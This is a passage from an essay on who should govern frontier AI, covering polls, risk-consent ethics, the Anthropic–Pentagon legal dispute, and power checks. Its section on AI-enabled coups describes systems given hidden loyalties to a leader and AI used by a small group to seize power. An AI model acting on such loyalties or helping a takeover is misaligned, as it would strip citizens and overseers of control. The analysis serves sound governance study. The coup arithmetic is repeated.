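The evidence on whether voters would stop progress is mixed. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on September 16–18, 2026, and found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China and that it could lead to medical breakthroughs, but they wanted to slow it down (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). People who feared all new technology would be unlikely to give these answers.

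But in a Data for Progress poll that same month, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The proposal would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. A Politico poll that asked about pausing more advanced models found less support, with 48% for a pause and 31% for continuing, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports. So Townhall may be right that voters would halt some research. But the comparison with faster horses doesn't help settle whether they would be wrong to do so, because that depends on how dangerous the research is.

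The article also concedes that democracy belongs in deciding "who holds power and how far that power reaches". An AI company that is only a seller may need no approval beyond its customers' choices. But if it also holds power over people who buy nothing from it, the article's own principle implies a need for democracy, and Cooper's question was fair.

### Imposing a risk without asking

The South African news site Daily Maverick quotes Tristan Harris, a longtime critic of the technology industry, as saying that "basically six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". He says the heads of the leading AI companies believe there is an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take that bet.

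Harris exaggerates in places. Investors, chip suppliers and governments have a say too, and Amodei, for one, resists giving a single figure for the risk. But his complaint would be almost as strong if 600 people were making the decisions and the risk were much lower. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. At Harris's 20%, the figure is 1.6 billion.

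The expected number of deaths is an average that leaves out a lot. Many people would consider a 1% chance of extinction worse than the certain loss of 80 million lives, because extinction would leave nobody to recover and no later generations. But AI that prevented a million deaths a year would save 80 million people in 80 years, so someone who cares only about the total number of deaths might accept the risk. Developers are still risking other people's lives, however good the odds.

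The obvious rule, that nobody may put others at risk without their consent, is hard to keep, as the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick explains in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believes that people have strong rights against anyone who would harm their bodies or property, and he asks how small a chance of such harm violates those rights. If any chance does, ordinary life becomes impossible. For example, drivers don't ask every pedestrian for permission, though American roads have a little more than one death per 100 million miles of driving, which gives a ten-mile trip to the shops roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of ending in someone's death.

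Nozick considers two ways to allow ordinary risks without allowing every risk. The first is to let people impose a risk without asking if the chance of harm is below a threshold. The threshold could be lower for worse harms, so that someone may take a fair chance of denting your car but only a tiny chance of killing you. The second is to let people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm.

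A threshold could work for extinction in principle. Before a particle collider on Long Island began operating in 2000, physicists examined whether its collisions could destroy the Earth. They argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Evidence like that might satisfy a society that set its limit at one in a hundred million. AI developers have no comparable evidence, and neither do people who think Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is far too high.

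Thresholds for single decisions also fail to limit the total risk. If each training run may carry a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, 100 such runs carry a chance of about 1%, even if every developer obeys the rule. Someone would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers. No company has the standing to do that for its rivals, let alone for everyone else.

Compensation after extinction is impossible because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Developers could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. American government agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. At $10 million per death, the payment for a 1% risk of death would be $100,000 per person. Paying that to eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, six or seven times what the world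 produces in a year. Poorer people might accept much less, but people also tend to want disproportionately more as a risk grows. Even a tenth of the total is far more than any company could pay.

A developer could answer that AI will compensate people for the risk with cures and cheaper goods. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a principle that might support this. He thinks exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly fits this principle, since most people both impose the danger and benefit from others' driving. AI fits less well, because a few companies impose the danger on everyone. Its benefits might still reach everyone, but people would value them differently. A man of 80 with a failing heart could sensibly accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a cure, while the parents of a healthy child might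 refuse, but neither has had that choice.

Nozick thinks that people who forbid a risky activity can owe compensation to those they stop. If a community bars someone with epilepsy from driving, it should compensate them for the loss, since driving is a normal part of life. Nozick does not extend this to someone who plays Russian roulette on other people, or to manufacturers who use unusual and dangerous methods. Training a frontier model seems closer to those cases, so even on a libertarian view the public could perhaps forbid it without compensating the developer.

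### Why the people affected are not just American voters

An American law against dangerous training would let Americans refuse the risk through their representatives, but Americans are only about 4% of humanity. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, said in his *remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* in Delhi in February 2026 that "a handful of countries" could not decide the future of AI and that it could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires".

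His objection draws on the all-affected principle, the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a far-reaching version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He starts from the problem that a democracy's members cannot settle who belongs to it by voting, because someone first has to decide who may vote. Countries mostly rely on borders, which are usually the result of wars, treaties and inheritance. Goodin thinks the important thing people in one territory share is their connected interests, and that democrats should base membership on those interests directly.

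The principle is hard to apply because who is affected can depend on the result of the vote. Suppose Congress votes on whether to allow a risky training run that would endanger Kenyans. If only people the decision actually affects may vote, nobody can tell whether Kenyans should vote until the vote is over. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He recognises that this is impractical, and suggests alternatives such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

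Nozick had already mocked the idea that being affected by a decision earns someone a vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, he wrote, her choice greatly affects all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. The example works because none of the men has a right to marry her. A narrower principle would give people a say only when a decision threatens something they do have a right to, such as not being killed. Everyone would therefore still have a say in decisions that risk human extinction.

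Extinction also avoids a common difficulty with the principle, which is that some people usually have more at stake than others and may deserve more say. Everyone alive would lose their life, so equal votes seem fair. When a company decides where to build a data centre, however, the neighbours can reasonably ask for a bigger say than people on another continent. The values a chatbot follows fall in between, since they matter mostly to its users, who live all over the world. Future generations would lose the most from extinction, but no voting system can include them.

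No world electorate exists, and at the United Nations governments speak for their people whether or not those people chose them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could consider how fast frontier AI should advance, which a few American companies now decide for themselves. Almost everyone would still have no seat in the assembly, though, and would need some reason to accept its decisions.

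### What polls say about AI

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", so scientific consensus alone would not be enough to end it. These conditions roughly match Lazar's "what" and "who" standards. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and tens of thousands of others.

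The statement does not define strong buy-in or specify which public must give it. As evidence that buy-in was missing, its organisers offered their survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not endorse the status quo as an opponent of the race, including anyone who was unsure.

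Other organisations have since run better polls. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. He left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can give absurd results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did. The table gives three of Roser's five surveys and three others on regulation and the pace of AI, including Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

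| Survey of American adults | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Pew Research Center) | February 17–23, 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac (Roser) | March 19–23, 2026; 1,397 people | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 55% harm, 34% good |
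| Pew (Roser) | June 22–28, 2026; 3,488 people | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% in the middle |
| AP-NORC (Fortune) | Published October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Ipsos (Roser) | October 9–13, 2026; 2,545 people | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
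| USC Annenberg (USC survey) | October 2026; 2,980 people | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | 76% too little |

The USC Annenberg result held across parties, with 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans saying that the government was doing too little. Opinion has become more negative. When Pew first asked whether people were more concerned or excited, in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. But a poll by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found voters more evenly divided, with 42% saying AI would be more helpful in future and 39% more harmful.

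Poll wording matters most when the question is about human extinction. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In October, 33% told Ipsos there was a high risk of extinction from AI. These results are compatible, since people can worry about something they think unlikely, but a campaigner could cite the first figure and a developer the second.

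These polls are strong evidence against any claim that Americans have already agreed to how companies develop AI. Silence can count as tacit consent only if people are not objecting, and most Americans object when polled. If they are badly informed, as a developer could argue, they could not have given valid consent either.

Polls are much weaker evidence of what people would agree to. Answering one takes little effort and has no binding effect, and respondents rarely have to weigh, say, a slower cure for cancer against a lower risk of disaster. If 76% had said they were happy with current regulation, that would not have authorised anyone to endanger the other 24%. Similarly, 68% support for the Sanders and Casar proposal does not make it law.

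People who object to companies making decisions about AI do not necessarily want the government to make them instead. In a Pew study, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, but even more, 67%, doubted that the government could regulate it, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which both parties' supporters said the American public should decide the future of AI, not Silicon Valley billionaires. A group launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned that poll, and the wording probably discouraged people from choosing the billionaires. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, so a candidate could ignore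 their views on it and still win most of their votes.

All these polls are American. When Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2024, 83% of respondents in China said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and Ipsos asked about products rather than superintelligence. Still, a worldwide vote on AI might not produce the result that some of the Americans calling for one want.

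## Whether governments have a better claim to decide

A worldwide vote on AI is not coming soon, but many countries already elect their governments. American voters can remove a president who handles AI badly, but not the head of OpenAI. Constitutions also limit what governments can do, and courts can enforce those limits. According to the argument from election, an elected government should therefore decide when it disagrees with an AI company about how to use AI.

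The Trump administration relied on this argument in its dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026, Hegseth announced that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces (reproduced in U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government in court, also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people.

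Elections distinguish governments from companies more clearly than legal limits do, because companies have to obey the law too. The case for letting governments decide therefore depends mainly on elections, and on why winning one should give anybody a right to decide.

### Why an equal vote might carry authority

Leaders who could lose the next election have a reason to treat voters well. That makes elections useful, but it doesn't explain why a citizen who is sure the government is wrong should accept its decision. The philosopher Thomas Christiano (not Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher) tries to explain this in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). In outline, he argues:

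1. Everyone's interests matter equally, so a society should advance them equally.
2. People disagree about what this requires, and their own interests and background bias their judgement.
3. They therefore need to be able to see that their society treats them as equals, which they cannot do if someone else's judgement simply prevails over theirs.
4. An equal say in making the laws treats people as equals in a way that everyone can see, including those who lose the vote.
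5. Someone who overrides the result puts her own judgement above everyone else's, and so treats her fellow citizens as inferiors.
6. So citizens have a duty to accept democratic decisions, even some that they think are mistaken.

Suppose a town votes to keep a road open to lorries, and a resident who thinks this is dangerous blocks the road at night. He may be right about the danger, and he may gain nothing by blocking the road. Christiano would object that his neighbours also had views about the road, and he acted as if only his counted. This objection doesn't assume that voters know best, so arguments against the wisdom of crowds don't refute it.

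The authority Christiano describes does depend on citizens having a roughly equal say. In a column for Bloomberg, Gautam Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Rival companies backed different candidates, and the winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, so the money did not buy the result. Mukunda thinks the spending could still frighten other politicians. If he is right, ordinary voters have less than an equal say, and the laws Congress passes have less of that authority.

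Christiano also argues that a majority loses its authority if it takes away some people's vote or basic freedoms, because it is then no longer treating them as equals. Mass surveillance could come close to this, because people may hesitate to organise against a government that can search everything they have said and bought. A government can hardly appeal to equal citizenship to justify a tool that undermines it.

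Within these limits, the argument gives Congress a better claim than any company to decide whether Americans may train dangerous models. A developer that broke a law against such training because it knew more about AI would be acting like the man who blocked the road.

### What an American election leaves out

Christiano's argument is about people who live under the same laws and vote on them. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the American military says that people make the final decisions when it uses these tools. Iranian civilians had no vote on whether that was enough, and an American election cannot settle the question if everyone whose life a decision threatens should have a say in it. Anthropic did not represent foreigners either. It refused to support surveillance of Americans, but its terms allowed the military to use Claude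 to analyse foreign intelligence.

Voters also cannot judge what they never hear about, a problem that Dahl's example of nuclear weapons also raised. In its dispute with Anthropic, the government complained that an executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. The judge in California found nothing in the government's official record to show whether the executive had questioned Claude's ability to do the job or the job's legality or morality. Voters see much less than a judge does, so they have little chance of working out what happened.

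Another difficulty is that people vote for a candidate, not for each decision the candidate will make. Hardly any Americans can have chosen a president in 2024 for his views on autonomous weapons. Hegseth set the rule that the military must be free to put AI to "any lawful use" in a January 2026 memorandum, without a vote in Congress.

A defender can fairly reply that elected officials have to make decisions nobody foresaw, since a government able to act only on its election promises could not respond to a pandemic. But the authority for those decisions belongs to a whole system, in which a legislature can change the rules and courts can enforce them. One official's reading of his powers is therefore not necessarily the people's decision.

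### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not object at first. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

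That autumn the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Some of Amodei's reasons were technical. He said Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's military expertise. But he also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

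As with Dahl's nuclear experts, Anthropic's technical knowledge supports its warning about reliability, but gives it no special authority to judge how far a government may watch its citizens.

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

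Amodei answered that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. In the post announcing the federal ban, Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth carried out his threat and also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

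The department had some reason to worry about a veto. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the department, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders wanted officials to call them in real time for any exception to the limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander would have needed the company's permission in the middle of an operation.

### What the courts decided

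Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She found no good reason to think that Anthropic would do so, and noted undisputed evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, but said that the department was free to choose another supplier.

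On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt that it did so "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But the court held that only what a supplier does to a product matters under this law, regardless of its reasons, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

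According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic could enforce its limits through training, the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". This resembles Pettit's argument about the kindly master. Pettit would presumably apply the same argument to the department, whose good intentions do not protect the people it might watch.

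Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Both rulings can stand because the laws differ, but the judges also saw the facts differently. Lin described the limits on military use as purely contractual. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the Washington court relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin also thought the government was retaliating against a critic, while the majority in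 Washington thought it had excluded a supplier for refusing a contract term.

The case tests the claim that the law restrains governments. The law did restrain the government in California, where Lin's order still blocks the wider measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). It restrained it less in Washington, where the court found that the department had skipped steps the law requires before excluding a supplier, but treated the error as harmless. In April the court had declined to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as reluctant to interfere with how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

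So the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

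### Two principles that both seem right

The government's side argues that an unelected company should not set limits on an elected government. Anthropic's side argues that a supplier may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. Most people would probably accept both principles, and usually they can, because the two parties don't have to do business with each other. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted the distribution of some of its products so that American states could not use them in executions. The elected governments that kept the death penalty could still look for other drugs or methods without Pfizer's help.

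The principle about elected governments leaves unclear what counts as setting a limit and who decides what is lawful. If merely refusing to sell counts as setting a limit, any company would have to supply whatever an official asked for. "All lawful uses" leaves the question of lawfulness largely to the department, at least at first, and the law has gaps. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives the example that American agencies can buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. He wants Congress to forbid this. Until it does, a company that refuses to help is setting a limit that elected legislators have not, and people will disagree about whether Congress left the gap on purpose.

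A government's final say over weapons also doesn't entitle it to ruin a company that won't supply them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. If the department had accepted and taken no further action against Anthropic, it would have kept control of its own operations without requiring the company to act against its principles.

The principle about suppliers does not cover cases where there is nobody else to buy from. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but also said he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic's refusal was therefore a weak veto. But if one company were years ahead of the rest and refused, it would in effect be deciding whether the country had a certain weapon.

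The principle also protects refusals that Anthropic's admirers might oppose, such as another developer refusing to let a health agency use its model to promote vaccination. It covers declining a job more clearly than abandoning one. A surgeon may decline to perform an operation but may not walk out halfway through, and a model that stops working in the middle of a battle is more like the surgeon who walks out. Lin found that Anthropic had no means of stopping its model in this way, but Katsas thought that training by itself was enough to create the danger.

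### If rulers no longer need people to cooperate

Anthropic's refusal is an example of an old restraint on governments, which is that rulers need other people's help. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that heads of state have always relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them. Ordinary people have had some influence because rulers needed their work and military service. AI could take over many of these roles. Stead and Hobbs add that the same could happen inside a company, whose chief executive now depends on a board and senior staff.

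Suppose a president who has lost an election needs ten commanders to keep him in power, and each has an 80% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11.

Suppose ten commanders must all agree to carry out an order, and each independently has a 0.8 chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. If obedient AI systems replace eight of them, only two people have to agree, and the chance rises to 0.8^2 = 0.64. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the danger still grows as the number of people who could refuse falls.

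In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways a small group could seize power. Leaders could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build a system could give it a hidden loyalty that would take effect after others had come to rely on it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out a takeover. Davidson and colleagues worry about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state.

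This is still speculative. Armies employ huge numbers of people, and if Amodei is right that Claude cannot reliably conduct autonomous warfare, it could not reliably carry out a coup either. But the danger threatens the argument from election, because voters can remove a president only if soldiers and officials stop obeying him once he has lost. If machines do their work, he may be able to ignore the result, and governments' claim to decide about AI would then weaken as AI became more powerful.

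One remedy would be to build systems that refuse unlawful orders. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should be subject to courts and legislation, and that a court or a legal review panel might hold an off switch. This could restore some of the lost restraint, but whoever trains the system gains power by deciding which orders it will refuse. Citizens may want a weapon that will refuse to fire on protesters, while commanders may fear that much the same feature would make it fail to engage. Soldiers also decide individually whether to obey, whereas thousands of copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse.

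In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranked those he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He included the companies because, as Axios quotes him, they "control large datacenters", know best how to use their models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

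Putting companies last is convenient for the head of an AI company, though he did not have to include them. The ranking is reasonable for deliberate seizures of power, because governments already have police and armies. It would be less suitable for accidents, where the companies that train the models might well come first.

In September 2026 Trump rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. Election gives a president a mandate that no company's chief executive has. But the argument from election depends on voters being able to replace him, and his strength and intelligence don't guarantee that. If he wanted to stay in office after losing an election, those qualities would make him harder to remove.

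### One government, many companies or several governments

If neither presidents nor chief executives are safe to rely on alone, it matters how power is divided. The table compares three ways of assigning major decisions about frontier AI.

| Who decides | Who can remove the decider | Who is left out | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One elected government | Its own voters | Everyone abroad | A ruler uses AI to escape the voters |
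| Many companies | Each company's directors or shareholders | Nearly everyone else | Competition punishes restraint |
| Several governments jointly | Each country's voters, but only for their own government | People in countries outside the group | Agreement comes too late or not at all |

A single government can act quickly and enforce its decisions, and people know whom to blame for them. These are advantages over a group of competing companies, but they would also make a single government dangerous if its leaders stopped answering to voters.

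Leaving decisions to many companies avoids giving all the power to a single decision-maker. If one company refuses to help the military, for example, the military can ask another. For the same reason, competition does little to restrain a bad government, which needs only one willing supplier. The companies also depend on the same few firms for computing capacity and chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI, and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced chips.

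Critics who fear that companies could become rulers often mention the East India Company. Mukunda writes that it began as a trading business in 1600 and came to govern much of India. It minted coins, ran courts and had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. After winning the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, it raised them during a famine that killed at least a million people. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, concedes that today's technology companies lack that economic and military power, but says their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. Amodei also makes the comparison, and worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

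History shows that a company can end up governing millions of people who never agreed to it. AI companies are a long way from that. They have no armies, and a social media post from Trump was enough to make federal agencies start dropping Anthropic. Still, Mukunda thinks the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were treated as equals when they joined the G7 leaders at their June 2026 summit. He objects that the executives represent only themselves and their investors, so any power they gain there reduces the power of people who represent everyone else.

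The history of the East India Company complicates the case for having governments decide instead of companies. The company had a royal charter, and in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money. After the Indian uprising of 1857, Britain took over the company's lands and army, but Indians still could not vote out the government that ruled them.

If several governments decided jointly, more people would be represented, and each government could watch the others. Amodei favours something like this. In September he told CBS that he would give up the technology to "the right combination of governments". When the reporter, Jo Ling Kent, asked if that meant handing over his company, he said "I don't know about handing over" but suggested "some kind of joint governance".

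Lovely concludes in Obsolete that Amodei would never fully submit to any government or group of governments. That is a lot to infer from a hesitant answer, especially as Amodei's June essay asks for a law that would let the American government block dangerous models. But Lovely has found a real gap, because someone has to say which combination is the right one. If Anthropic does, it is judging its own case and keeps the power to decide when it must give up power.

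Amodei proposes a coalition that starts with democracies. Its members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, and he hopes the whole world would eventually join. Until then, people outside the coalition would be under pressure from it but have no vote in its decisions. International efforts to govern AI already leave many countries out. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites a United Nations report which found that seven wealthy countries took part in all of the most prominent efforts and more than a hundred countries took part in none.

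Past attempts at joint control have mostly disappointed their supporters. The same essay reviews a history of plans to put military aircraft and atomic energy under international control. Both plans failed, though more modest international oversight of civil aviation and atomic energy survived. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations promised to negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" on which armed forces each country would place at the Security Council's disposal, but no country has ever concluded one. Governments may therefore find it easier to inspect one another's AI than to run it together.

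The United States and China have begun more modestly. Besides the hotline for AI incidents, the American government announced talks with China after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026. It called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The talks include China, which Amodei's coalition would at first leave out, and no worldwide limit on AI could work without it. But the argument that governments may decide because they are elected does not support China's part in any agreement, because its people cannot vote their leaders out. About four in five people live in neither country, so they would have no vote over either government's part.

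## Checks that could make the power answerable

A check on power lets others stop or correct what the holder of that power does, or punish the holder for it. No check on AI could be run by people accountable to everyone AI affects, because no electorate includes them all. Every available check would fail a standard that required a full democratic mandate, so comparing them requires a less demanding one.

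### A standard for imperfect institutions

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which makes rules for people in many countries who did not elect it. They think the consent of states cannot make such a body legitimate, because many states are tyrannies that lack legitimacy themselves. They presume that a global body needs the continuing consent of democratic states, but don't think this is enough. Weak democracies often have little choice but to consent, and people in other countries have no part in the agreement. A global democracy would need a worldwide political community, which does not exist.

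Their own standard has three main criteria:

- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security.
- *Comparative benefit.* It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better without costing too much to set up.
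- *Integrity.* It must roughly keep to its own procedures and goals. The United Nations failed badly here in the 1990s, when it let Iraq sell oil to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

An institution that falls short on one criterion may still deserve support if the alternatives are grim and it can correct the fault.

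Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane add accountability. Like Bovens, they require information and the possibility of sanctions, but they also ask who judges the institution. The World Bank was highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donor countries rather than to the people its loans affected. People outside an institution must therefore be able to contest the terms of its accountability, including which standards apply and whose interests count. They need information to do this, and an institution that persistently withholds it should be presumed illegitimate.

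This standard suits institutions that people need before ideal ones exist. After an earthquake, a town may need someone to ration clean water before it can hold an election. If a committee treats people decently, does better than having no one in charge, follows its own rules and makes its records public, residents have good reason to cooperate with it while pressing for changes. Refusing to support any institution until it is fully just would be self-defeating, because making the world more just takes working institutions.

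An AI developer would have a weak claim to be such a committee, because Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies that states had created, and nobody set up Anthropic or OpenAI on the public's behalf. Keohane later adapted the standard to places without a strong government or a genuine democratic public. The United States has a strong government, so a developer there must also show that it does better than a regulator would. The standard is more useful for judging the checks on developers. For each check, it matters who can stop what, whose information they rely on, and who can remove the check.

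### Anthropic's trust after the share listing

Anthropic's main internal check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to know about subjects such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the directors they choose could presumably outvote the others to replace him or delay a model.

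When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion and gained many owners with an interest in profit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use it. Any four co-founders who agree can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined on those matters.

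This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to release a model too soon. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which should weaken their own financial motive. But the arrangement also makes them very hard to remove. In its filing, the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which appeals to their character and knowledge, not to any mandate.

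The founders can also help to abolish the trust. NPR reports that this takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders' votes, so a single founder who sided with the trustees could save it. If all seven agree, they need allies only if their own 50.1% does not count towards that majority. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, so a long delay could be expensive for them.

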